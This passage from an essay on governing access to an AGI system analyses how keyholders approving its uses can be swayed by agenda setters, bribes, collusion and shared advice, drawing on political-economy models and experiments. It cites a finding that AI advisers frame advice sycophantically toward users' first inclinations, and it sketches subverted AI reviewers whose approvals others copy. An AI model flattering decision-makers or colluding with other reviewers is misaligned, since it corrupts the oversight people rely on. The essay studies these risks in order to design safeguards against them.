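The stakes also change the calculation for AGI keyholders. The keyholder who faced odds of 30 to 1 should sign if the two mistakes are equally bad, but she should refuse if approving an abuse is more than 30 times worse than refusing a good use, as it surely is for many of the acts on a founder's list. However, most requests will be legitimate, which favors signing. If 99 in 100 are, the odds after the other five approve are about 2,900 to 1, and a suspicious result looks more like a false alarm. Keyholders who have signed hundreds of harmless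 requests will be in roughly this position when the first harmful one arrives.

A charter can reduce the temptation to defer. It could require each keyholder to record what her own check found before she learns how anyone else voted, and then have the group discuss the results before the binding vote. It could also make a first refusal lead to an investigation and a second vote, as a mistrial leads to a new trial, so that a keyholder with a doubt doesn't have to choose between hiding it and blocking the request for good. These measures don't help against keyholders who know that a use is an abuse and want it anyway.

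## Deciding who proposes and who advises

Keyholders usually vote on requests that someone else wrote, using information that someone else gathered. Many proposals may be able to reach the threshold, and the agenda setter chooses which one the others must accept or reject.

### The proposer's choice

In the simplest model, the agenda setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the status quo stays if the offer fails. Tsebelis shows that the setter will propose the policy it likes best among those the other veto players would accept.

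Suppose A, B and C disagree about ordinary policy but all want more entrenchment. All three must agree to change the status quo, which is (0, 0). If C proposes, it can propose its own ideal point, (0, 2.5). A and B accept because they are each 3.61 steps from the status quo and only 3.04 from C's ideal point.

A can't do as well. B accepts only points within 3.61 steps of its ideal point at (3, 2). The point in that circle nearest to A is on the line between A and B, at about (−0.61, 2). C accepts that point too.

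| Proposer | Outcome | Proposer's distance from its ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.61, 2) | 2.39 |
| B | (0.61, 2) | 2.39 |
| C | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

C gains the most from proposing because its position on ordinary policy is between those of the other two. But entrenchment ends up between 2 and 2.5 no matter who proposes, because all three want it. Rotating the right to propose among these keyholders would therefore make ordinary policy fairer to each of them but do almost nothing for the public.

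Giving the right to propose to D, who wants less entrenchment, would offer more protection. Under a three-of-four rule, A, B and C can outvote D. But if only D may submit proposals on entrenchment, D can prevent a vote by not submitting one. An exclusive right to propose therefore includes a veto, whatever the voting threshold. This protection disappears if the charter lets a deputy propose whenever D is away.

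Official titles are a poor guide to who sets the agenda. Tsebelis points out that although American presidents dominate public debate, Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. Presidents keep asking for a line-item veto, the power to strike out single provisions, which suggests that they have little control over the text. In an AGI project, the chair of the board may likewise have less influence than the engineer who drafts the requests. Anyone judging a charter should ask who writes the text and who can amend it before the vote.

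### Why a worse default helps the proposer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) models local referendums, such as votes on school budgets, to work out how much a setter can extract. An official proposes a budget, and a majority of voters must approve it. If voters reject it, spending falls back to an amount fixed by law. The official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that can pass, perhaps out of a sincere belief in schools.

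Suppose the voter whose support decides the result would like to spend 100, and dislikes spending 20 too much exactly as much as spending 20 too little. If the fallback is 80, she will accept anything up to 120. If it is 40, she will accept up to 160, and if the schools would get nothing at all, up to 200. With her ideal at *m* and a fallback *s* below it, the limit is

2*m* − *s*

so every dollar taken off the fallback adds a dollar to what the official can get. If the fallback is already 100 or more, no increase can pass. Romer and Rosenthal prove the general result, that a lower fallback never reduces the approved budget, without assuming this symmetry.

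This leads to a result they call seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because that raises the fallback and weakens the threat. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on a base tied to its 1916 spending and increased by 6% a year. If the model is right, spending little in 1916 gave a district's school board a stronger threat 60 years later.

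The same threat can defeat a keyholder who opposes abuse. D's ideal point is one step from the status quo, and D normally refuses any increase in entrenchment. Suppose a foreign power is attacking hospital computers, and the AGI system could stop the attack if all four keyholders approved. D thinks leaving the hospitals undefended would be as bad as an outcome three steps from D's ideal point. C proposes a package that defends the hospitals and raises entrenchment to 1.9. D signs because that outcome is 2.9 steps away, slightly better than leaving the hospitals undefended. Without D, C would have raised entrenchment to 2.5, so D's veto reduced it by only 0.6.

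The setter's power depends on nobody else being able to propose an alternative. If D could put the defence of the hospitals to a vote on its own, C would have to choose between approving it and leaving patients at risk. C might still refuse, hoping that D gives way first, so a counter-proposal doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A better default is more reliable. If the keyholders approved a narrow defence of hospitals in advance, the hospitals would be protected even in a deadlock, and D could refuse the rest of C's proposal.

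### Bargaining with a veto in the laboratory

These models assume that people use whatever power the rules give them. *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter, 1996) analysed committees in which only some members have a veto, and concluded that members without one should earn nothing. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested the theory by having people divide real money in committees where one member had a veto. The money shrank after each rejected proposal, by 50% in some committees and by 5% in others (Sung, 2007, *Dissertation abstract*).

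Committees with a veto player took longer to agree than committees without one, and veto players' proposals won less support than other members' proposals. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) gives figures from an early version of the study for inexperienced participants in the 5% condition. About 54% of these committees agreed in the first round. When the veto player shared the money with only one other member, he got 62% if he had made the proposal and 52% if the other member had. The theory predicted 92% and 80%. Veto players therefore got much less than predicted, but they got more when they made the proposal.

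Drouvelis and his colleagues ran a similar experiment in which three students divided 120 points. A proposal needed the consent of the veto player and one of the other two, and the number of points did not shrink after a rejection. The veto player's predicted share was 98%, but in agreements that gave points to only two students, he got 67% as proposer and 61% otherwise. The third student got nothing in 72% of all games, and in 86% over the last four of the ten games.

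Of the students, that third one most resembles the public outside a keyholder group, because the others could reach a deal without him. The students changed roles from game to game, so many of them knew what it was like to be left out, but they still learned to leave others out.

Nunnari (2018), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, added a rule that matters for entrenchment, under which each division stayed in force until the committee agreed on another. In his experiment, 96 students in committees of three divided two dollars in each round. The veto player's share tended to rise, and once it reached two thirds, it fell below that level in only 2% or 3% of rounds.

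Sung concluded that committees should limit veto players' right to propose, for example by not letting them take the chair. Nunnari's theory supports this only in part. In it, a veto player who proposes less often still takes everything eventually, but more slowly, and the other members are safe only if the veto player can never propose. Nunnari's experiment did not test limits on proposing, because it varied only how likely the bargaining was to continue.

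In these experiments only one person had a veto. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* compared majority rule with unanimity, which gives everyone a veto. Under unanimity, participants rejected more offers and lost more money to delay, but divided the money more equally, and everyone got a share. This is encouraging for the keyholders themselves, but provides little evidence about how people without a vote would fare.

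Students dividing money bargain anonymously, know exactly what each proposal is worth to them, and don't risk prison for a bad decision. Keyholders will know each other, argue about the facts, and have moral concerns and fears that a payment of about £12 doesn't raise. We can therefore learn almost nothing about an AGI project from the percentages. Two patterns are more credible: the right to propose makes a veto more valuable, and people with power become less generous as they learn what they can get away with. Both follow from incentives that keyholders would also have.

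Moving the right to propose from keyholders to the staff would separate the two powers, but it would also make the staff the agenda setter. A school superintendent, for example, has no more votes than anyone else in the district and still gets a bigger budget than the voters want. For most uses of AGI, letting every keyholder propose is probably safer than giving anyone the sole right to do so.

### When every keyholder hears the same advice

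The proposer often also writes the briefing, and so influences what the keyholders believe about the proposal. Even an honest briefing can mislead all of them in the same way, so relying on a single adviser raises *c*, the chance in the earlier formula that all the keyholders share one view and approve an abuse together.

How much a shared adviser correlates keyholders' errors depends on how far they follow its advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. If keyholders gave two thirds of the weight to one shared adviser, and the adviser's errors and their own initial errors were independent and equally large, the errors in any two keyholders'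 final judgements would have a correlation of 0.8.

People seem to be more stubborn about what they value. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

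A decision about AGI involves both kinds of judgement. Whether a foreign power has broken into the voting machines is a question of fact, and whether to postpone the election if it has is largely a question of values. Shared advice is probably more dangerous for the first question, though this is only an inference, since neither experiment involved officials or decisions this important.

AI advice may also match what people want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, found that the model framed its advice in favour of each person's first inclination. A keyholder already leaning towards approval could come away more confident, with new reasons to approve.

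### Different models make the same mistakes

Recent evidence suggests that giving each keyholder an AI adviser from a different company is a less effective remedy than it seems.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. To measure how much independent information they provided, Kohli used a standard formula,

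effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous agreement would have been almost infallible.

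By the same formula, five keyholders whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones.

The models were even more alike in forecasting, which is closer to what keyholders do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These were old models, such as GPT-4o, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they all failed on the same question about twice as often as a statistical model of their shared errors predicted.

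Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety helps so little. If two advisers each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

In their tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each adviser's error rate is *p* = 0.2, that would reduce the chance that both accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the error rate to 0.1 while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%. In the tests, mixing families helped slightly under one way of reading the models' judgements and not at all under another.

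Keyholders should look first for accurate advisers, then for ones who draw on different evidence. Five AI systems reading the same staff report will probably repeat its errors, but one investigator who visits the data centre and interviews the operators can find out that the report is false.

Several AI advisers may still be useful for raising objections. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. A majority vote was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model. But for 98% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A charter could therefore treat a single adviser's objection as a reason to investigate, instead of letting the other advisers outvote it. This would produce many false alarms, so it suits rare and irreversible acts better than everyday requests.

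### Weighing the remedies

Giving each keyholder separate advisers makes secrets harder to keep. If each of five keyholders has three advisers with access to the system, fifteen more people can leak its secrets. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 14%. That risk is a serious drawback when the secrets are model weights or unpublished security flaws, but it helps when the secret is a plan to postpone an election, because the people planning an abuse have the most to fear from a leak. Advisers therefore need to see the purpose and effects of a request, but most of them don't need access to the weights.

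With open logs, every keyholder can see what the system has done, so the staff can't run it at one level and report another. The fictional oversight committee in the scenario *AI 2027* has shared logs like these. But an AGI system may produce far more records than a person can read, so the keyholders will need software to summarise them. If they all use the same summary, they again depend on a single adviser. The logs also reveal the system's methods and targets to anyone who steals a copy. To reduce this risk, the project could keep the full record in a secure room and regularly send each keyholder a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone altered them later. The fingerprint can't expose entries that were false from the start, so each keyholder's inspectors should also check samples of the log against the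 machines.

Both remedies take time. An independent investigation of a request might need several days, which is acceptable for a new surveillance programme but too slow during a cyberattack. Urgent uses should rely on narrow permissions that the keyholders have already examined, because a leader can otherwise avoid every check by calling a request urgent.

The right to make counter-proposals sacrifices less secrecy but can also slow decisions, since each new text needs its own examination. It matters who has the right, as Tsebelis argues about popular initiatives, in which groups compete to put questions to a referendum. If groups can pay people to collect signatures, rich ones with extreme aims may set the agenda, whereas requiring volunteers favours questions that many people care about. A charter that gives every keyholder the right to counter-propose, with a short deadline, would usually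 break a monopoly on proposals.

The right to propose alternatives would not be enough when every keyholder likes the package. E, for example, accepted some entrenchment in exchange for a shift in ordinary policy, and A accepted the policy shift in exchange for the entrenchment, so neither has any reason to propose something else. If the charter automatically required separate votes on anything that affects elections, courts or the keyholders' own terms, E would reject the entrenchment, A would reject the policy shift, and the status quo would survive. However, E and A could still get the package by promising to vote for each other's half.

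## Testing for deals, bribes and pressure

A promise to trade votes is one kind of side payment, meaning anything a keyholder gets for her approval apart from the effects of the proposal. Money, a job, a contract for a relative or a share of power also count. Maps of preferences leave out side payments, so they overstate how well disagreement among keyholders protects the public.

D, for example, refused every increase in entrenchment that A, B and C wanted. Suppose one unit of money makes up for one step of distance. A move from (0, 0) to (0, 2) brings A and B each 0.6 steps closer to their ideal points and C 2 steps closer, a combined gain of 3.2. It takes D 2 steps further away. A, B and C can therefore pay D slightly more than 2 and still share a gain of about 1.2. Once keyholders can pay each other, a proposal can pass whenever the gains of those who like it exceed the losses of those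 who don't. The public's losses don't count here, because the keyholders don't need the public's consent.

### What a decision costs

Suppose five keyholders would approve an abuse in return for payments of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Each keyholder's price depends on what she expects to lose from the abuse, her risk of prison and how much her conscience troubles her. A leader who wants the abuse buys the cheapest set of approvals that satisfies the approval rule. Someone who wants to stop a legitimate use buys the cheapest set of refusals that blocks it. Suppose also that each keyholder charges the same for a refusal as for an approval.

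| Rule | Cost of buying approval | Cost of buying a block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 9 = 20 | 1 |

If control of the AGI system is worth 100 to the leader, he profits by 94 under the three-of-five rule and by 80 under unanimity, so neither rule deters him. Unanimity more than triples his costs, but it lets a business rival or a foreign government block a useful medical programme by paying 1.

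Adding more keyholders like these five raises the price of approval slowly. Their prices average 4, so a unanimity rule would need 25 of them to bring the total to 100, and any one of the 25 could accept payment to refuse. Under the same rule, a single keyholder with a price above 100 would be enough. She adds no protection under the three-of-five rule, because the leader can buy the three cheapest approvals, unless three of the five are as expensive as she is. Payments also give absorbed keyholders some value, since a leader who has to buy everyone's consent must buy theirs too.

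Threats lower the price of the keyholders' approval, and the leader doesn't have to carry them out if they work. If he can credibly threaten each keyholder with a loss of 5, the four cheapest will approve for almost nothing and the fifth for about 4, so unanimity costs about 4 instead of 20.

The leader may not need the money in advance, either. He can promise ministries or a share of what the AGI produces, and deliver them once he has control. Keyholders have good reason to doubt such a promise, because by then he will no longer need them. AGI might remove this obstacle to a conspiracy, because the conspirators could write their shares into the model specification and have the system enforce the deal against all of them, including the leader. A proposed change to the specification that gives named people lasting rights over the system is therefore a strong warning sign.

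### Buying a majority with pennies

The price of 6 assumes that the leader pays a fixed sum for each vote. Dal Bó (2004) shows in *Bribing Voters* that a cleverer offer can capture a majority almost for free. In his example, three neighbours jointly own a green area and decide by majority vote whether to sell it to a developer on terrible terms. Suppose each would lose 5 from the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus 5 if that vote is decisive.

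| How many of the other two vote yes | Her result if she votes no | Her result if she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 0 | −5 + 5 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Both | −5 | −4.99 |

She is a penny better off voting yes whatever the others do, and they are in the same position. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets approval for three pennies. Promising each other to refuse doesn't help, since each neighbour still gains a penny by breaking the promise.

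The same offer works on the five keyholders if the leader promises each of them a penny, plus her own price if her vote is decisive. Under a three-of-five or four-of-five rule, all five approve, so no single vote is decisive and he pays 0.05. Under unanimity every approval is decisive, so he has to pay all five in full, a total of 20.05. Moving from four required approvals to five therefore multiplies the cost by about 400, whereas with ordinary bribes it nearly doubled the cost.

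The trick works only under demanding conditions. The voters must trust the briber to pay, and they must care only about the outcome and the money. In the version published in 2007, Dal Bó says a key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. If he can offer only a flat sum for each yes, or if the ballot is secret and he can pay only when the proposal passes, he has to compensate a majority in full. For the three neighbours, that costs 10.

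A cruder version needs no elaborate contract. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa went about bribing jurors. Testimony suggests he tried to convince them that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this thinks her vote hardly matters, so she will sell it for less.

Dal Bó also considers voters who suffer for casting a bad vote whatever the result, because of their conscience or because their constituents are watching. If each neighbour loses *L* from the sale and *v* from voting yes, the developer has to spend at least the smaller of

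2(*L* + *v*) and 3*v*

With *L* = 5, that is 3 when *v* is 1, 12 when *v* is 4, and 50 when *v* is 20. If *v* comes entirely from other people seeing the vote, a secret ballot removes it and leaves a price of 10. Publishing the votes then protects better only if *v* is above about 3.3. Dal Bó uses this trade-off to explain why citizens should vote in secret while legislators may do better to vote in public. Keyholders resemble legislators here, provided the public learns how they voted while it can still punish them.

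Another of his remedies lets the committee switch to unanimity, by a secret vote, after hearing the briber's offers. If the switch needs everyone's agreement, the briber only has to compensate one person for blocking it. If any one member can force the switch, bribery succeeds only when the briber gains more than all the voters together lose. For AGI keyholders, this second version amounts to a veto, because whoever forces unanimity can then refuse. It therefore carries the same risk that someone buys a refusal for 1.

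Dal Bó calls a decision efficient if it maximises the combined welfare of the briber and the committee. By that standard, an abuse that gains the leader 100 and leaves the keyholders 20 worse off is efficient. His remedies can make the leader pay for the keyholders' losses, but his model leaves out everyone else's losses. He also shows that committee members who can make binding contracts with each other can raise the bribe to the briber's whole gain. Keyholders who did this would still allow the abuse, but for 100 instead of 20.

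As real-world evidence of cheap influence, he cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spent on politics. This fits his model but doesn't rule out other explanations, because politicians may have favoured many of those policies anyway.

### Whether checks make keyholders cheaper to buy

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) are more optimistic in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They argue that checks and balances protect the public when the executive and the legislature have opposing interests and neither can set policy alone. Each then disciplines the other. In a companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they warn that a badly designed separation can hurt voters by creating a common pool problem. This arises when several bodies can draw on the same resource, since each gets the full benefit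 of what it uses but bears only part of the cost. An AGI project would have this problem if the company, the army and the president's office could each approve their own uses without the others' consent.

Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that checks make politicians cheaper to bribe by stopping them from enriching themselves. In their model, a president cares about poor voters and about his own income. Without checks, he sets taxes, gives some of the revenue to the poor and keeps some. With checks, the legislature controls any revenue left for politicians and would keep all of it, so the president leaves none. Because he then has no extra income, he values a bribe highly, and a rich elite can pay him to give less to the poor.

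Suppose the president's satisfaction from money grows with its square root, and that without checks he would take 10.

| Situation | President receives | Poor voters lose | Elite gains after paying the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks, elite not organised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, elite organised | 10 as a bribe | 20 | 10 |

The elite can't profitably bribe the unchecked president because he already has the mix of income and policy he likes best. With these numbers, poor voters are better off with checks only if the elite organises less than half the time. Acemoglu and his colleagues get similar results when they model the checks as veto players.

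Acemoglu and colleagues draw their evidence from Latin America, where voters have approved new constitutions that strengthened presidents, with 72% in favour in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. In surveys from 18 countries, poorer people and supporters of redistribution were relatively more likely to back a president closing the congress where an elite seemed to have captured politics. This suggests that voters feared elite control, but it is weak evidence that checks had made politicians cheaper to bribe. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the presidents never made that argument in their speeches.

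The three models disagree partly because Persson and his colleagues consider officials who abuse their own power, while the other two models consider someone who pays officials to abuse it. Persson and his colleagues' more optimistic account relies on a conflict of interest that a side payment can remove. Dal Bó finds that unanimity makes bribery harder because the briber has to buy every vote, but each vote may cost less when power is shared. If an unchecked leader would cost 15 to bribe and five checked keyholders would cost 2 each, bribing all five would cost only 10.

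For AGI, the danger usually comes from a leader inside the group, so the size of the conflict and the number of necessary approvals probably matter most. Acemoglu's argument matters more when an outside company or government wants the system. It also complicates the earlier idea of giving an opposition leader a short, non-renewable term, because she would have less to gain from entrenchment but also less to lose by selling her approval. A generous pension that she forfeits if a court finds that she took a bribe would give her more to lose without giving her a reason to entrench herself.

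### Two signatures in the laboratory

Banks and public agencies often apply the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a transaction. Experiments disagree about whether it reduces corruption.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants play a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. Other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders represented the public and lost real money.

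In some groups, two officials had to agree to both the bribe and the favour. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute, after which either could block the deal.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving as much as a single official would | 47% |
| Two officials who split the bribe | 42% |

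If each of two officials had independently agreed a quarter of the time, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded. Requiring a second signature instead nearly doubled corruption. Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at working out how to make money. A selfish official earns the most in any one round by keeping the bribe and skipping the favour, so corruption lasts only if the official sees that keeping the briber happy will earn more later. He concludes from the officials' messages that talk of profit displaced concern for others. This mechanism would matter less for a single decisive act such as a coup, because nobody needs to keep anyone happy afterwards.

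Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a different result in *Do Two Bribe Less Than One?* (2019). They put the second person on the briber's side, so two people had to agree to pay, and didn't let them talk. Requiring two people to agree made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In the student seminar paper *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether communication explains the conflict. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted. Half of the officials who couldn't talk accepted, as did 52% of those who could chat for 30 seconds first. But the share of bribes that both officials accepted was 25% without the chat and 41% with it. The 25% is exactly what independent decisions would produce, while the 41% implies a correlation of about 0.56 by the formula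 used earlier for two advisers. Talking barely changed how often each official accepted but made the two more likely to decide alike, so joint refusals also rose, from 25% to 38%.

The 177 participants received snacks instead of money, so the percentages mean little. The pattern is still plausible, and *Communication increases collaborative corruption* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Keyholders will be able to talk to each other, so Schikora's experiment resembles their situation more than Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's does.

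Talking directly may not even be necessary. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that requiring a second approval reduced corruption because bribers became less certain of success. Adding a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept eliminated this benefit. An adviser who works for several keyholders could act as such a go-between.

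Collusion is common in corporate fraud, even though companies take precautions against it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by fraud examiners in which 51% of internal frauds involved more than one person. In a KPMG study of 750 fraudsters, 62% had colluded, and the colluders tended to be more senior and to have worked longer at the company. These figures cover only people who were caught, and two-person controls may have prevented many frauds by people acting alone.

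### When people lie together

People may also cheat together without anyone bribing them. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes an experiment in which one person privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, both earned money, and higher numbers paid more. Honest pairs would match about three times in 20 rounds, but the pairs reported about five times as many matches. People lied less when they did a similar task alone.

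Weisel and Shalvi found that lying fell when they changed the payments so that one partner no longer gained from a higher match. It made almost no difference which partner's payments they changed, although the second partner decided whether the numbers matched. This suggests that, under a unanimity rule, removing one keyholder's stake in an abuse may help even if she isn't the last to sign.

Later studies make this less certain. In *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the version with shared profits and found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. Beck and colleagues (2020) found no difference when profits were shared, and Bonfim and Silva (2018) found that sharing them reduced joint dishonesty.

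Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in the meta-analysis *Collaborative Dishonesty*. Groups were more dishonest when more money was at stake and when their lies harmed no third party. They were also more dishonest in laboratories than in the field, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. For keyholders deciding on an abuse, the stakes would be enormous, which should make them more dishonest, but so would the harm to others, which should make them less so. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, because no laboratory can offer participants a share in running a country. Harm to a medical charity did not deter Schikora's officials, however.

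Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues concluded in *Similarity Increases Collaborative Cheating* (2020) that people cheat together more when they are alike. This gives founders another reason not to choose five keyholders from the same party, school or company. Such keyholders want similar things and may also find it easier to break rules together.

Andrighetto and her colleagues let partners cheat each other, which most of these experiments don't allow. Groups of six played 30 rounds in which two people could cheat the experimenter together, but one could also double-cross the other. Betrayal was common and joint cheating went badly when players knew only a little about their current partner's past. Joint cheating did better when everyone could see everyone else's past reports, because players could find reliable accomplices. Records shared only among the keyholders can therefore help them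 conspire, so the inspectors who read an AGI system's logs should include people who report to somebody outside the group.

### AI reviewers as co-signers

An AGI project might use AI agents as extra signatories, each checking a request before it reaches the human keyholders. An AI reviewer has no use for bribes such as property or a government post. But Leib reports that joint dishonesty is contagious among people, and AI reviewers that can see each other's decisions might influence one another in a similar way.

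As a rough illustration, suppose five AI reviewers must all approve a request, and an attacker subverts one of them. If the other four see its approval go through and each copies it with probability 0.9, all four will approve about 66% of the time. If they can't see it and each independently makes the same mistake 2% of the time, the chance that all four approve is less than one in a million. An agent that copies a shortcut on a task might still refuse an obviously terrible request, such as approving a coup. Still, the difference is large enough to justify keeping AI reviewers apart until each has recorded its decision. They should also not share a memory, and when the project discovers a false approval, it should replace all of them, not just the subverted one.

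### Signs of a deal

Corrupt and honest approvals can look the same in the minutes, so changes in behaviour are more informative. The cheap bribes Dal Bó describes can produce anything from a majority with one vote to spare to unanimity, so a lopsided vote does not rule out bribery.

An auditor can start by comparing votes. Two keyholders who each approve 90% of requests will agree 82% of the time if they decide independently. If they agreed on 82 of the first 100 requests and then on 98 of the next 100, something has probably changed. The cause may be innocent, such as a run of easy requests. The change is more suspicious if the new agreement covers unrelated subjects, or if a keyholder drops a long-held objection without citing any new fact.

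An auditor should next examine the keyholders' finances and contacts. A keyholder may sell her approval for a relative's contract, an investment in her company or a promise of a job in two years, so the auditor needs to see her finances for some time after she leaves. The auditor should also look into any go-between who meets the keyholders one by one before each vote, and anyone who asks for proof of how a keyholder voted, since a buyer who pays by the vote needs that proof before paying. Criminals sometimes secure each other's loyalty by exchanging compromising information, so the auditor should also ask what the keyholders know about one another.

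None of these signs proves a deal, and a leader could use a weak suspicion to discredit a keyholder who refuses him. The auditor should therefore be able to delay a use of the AGI and publish the evidence, but not cancel anyone's key.

### Raising the price

A reward for reporting bribes raises every keyholder's price. If each of the five could earn 30 by turning in the briber, the prices would rise from 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 to 31, 32, 33, 35 and 39. Buying unanimity would cost 170, more than control is worth to the leader, while buying three of five would cost 96, which still leaves him a small profit. The reward has to come from a court or fund that the conspirators won't control if they win. That court or fund must pay only for evidence such as recordings or bank transfers, since otherwise people could profit by inventing accusations. Leib recommends forgiving whistleblowers for their own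 part when they come forward, which would also let a keyholder change her mind after taking the first payment.

Keyholders take a greater personal risk in approving an abuse if the public will find out. The charter could require the project to publish each vote and the purpose of the use after a fixed delay, except for details that a court agrees must stay secret. The delay has to be short, because exposure a year after a coup would not deter anyone. Keyholders should also discuss requests on the record, with an outside observer in the room. Banning discussion would make collusion even harder, but it would also prevent a keyholder from warning the others about a fault she found.

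The most useful keyholder is one who would lose more from the abuse than the leader could offer her. Such people are rare, because a leader who gains control of AGI will have a great deal to offer. A large group is harder to compensate than one person. Dal Bó notes that someone who wanted to rig a general election with the cheap bribes he describes would probably have to advertise them in the mass media. A charter could use this by requiring a referendum before anyone postpones an election or changes whose orders the system follows. A referendum is too slow and public to help stop a cyberattack, but neither of these changes should ever be urgent or secret.

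## Protecting keyholders from removal by one another

A leader who cannot win a keyholder's approval may be able to replace her instead. Suppose A, B, C and D must all approve any increase in entrenchment, but any three of them can dismiss the fourth and choose a successor. D refuses a move from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The other three can dismiss D, appoint a successor who shares their views, and then approve the move unanimously. Three keyholders can therefore secure all four approvals that the charter requires for an abuse.

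The real threshold is therefore the smallest number of people who can carry out an abuse by any route, including dismissals, new appointments and changes to the charter. If three of the four could amend the approval rule, they wouldn't need to dismiss D.

### How a keyholder loses her veto

Anyone judging a charter should ask who appoints, dismisses, replaces and pays each keyholder. If the leader can dismiss a keyholder at will, her veto is nominal, even if the charter gives her the right to refuse. A fixed term protects her less if the leader decides whether to renew it, because she has a reason to please him from the first day.

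Besides a salary, a keyholder needs investigators, a secure office and clearance to read the system's logs. A leader who cannot dismiss her could still cut her budget or withdraw her clearance, so that she keeps her vote but lacks the information to base it on.

Adding seats can dilute a veto without removing anybody. Under a four-of-five rule, two opponents can block an abuse. If the leader adds four loyal keyholders and the threshold stays at four, the newcomers can approve anything by themselves. A threshold of four fifths of all keyholders would protect the veto slightly better. With nine seats it requires eight approvals, so the two opponents could still block, but they would lose their veto if the leader added a tenth loyal keyholder. The charter therefore has to fix the number of seats as well as the threshold.

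If each keyholder holds part of a cryptographic secret, someone must be able to replace lost parts. But an administrator who can cancel one part and issue another can remove a keyholder without a vote by claiming that she lost hers. Reissuing a part should therefore require at least as many approvals as the most dangerous use of the system.

### How allies restrain a dictator

Dictatorships provide plenty of evidence on how people who share power remove one another. The political scientist Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a dictator's allies can effectively stop him from taking power at their expense only by threatening to replace him. No independent authority can enforce a deal between them, and either side can always use violence to settle a dispute.

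Allies often carry out the threat of removal. Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. The cause is clear in 303 of these cases.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
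| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

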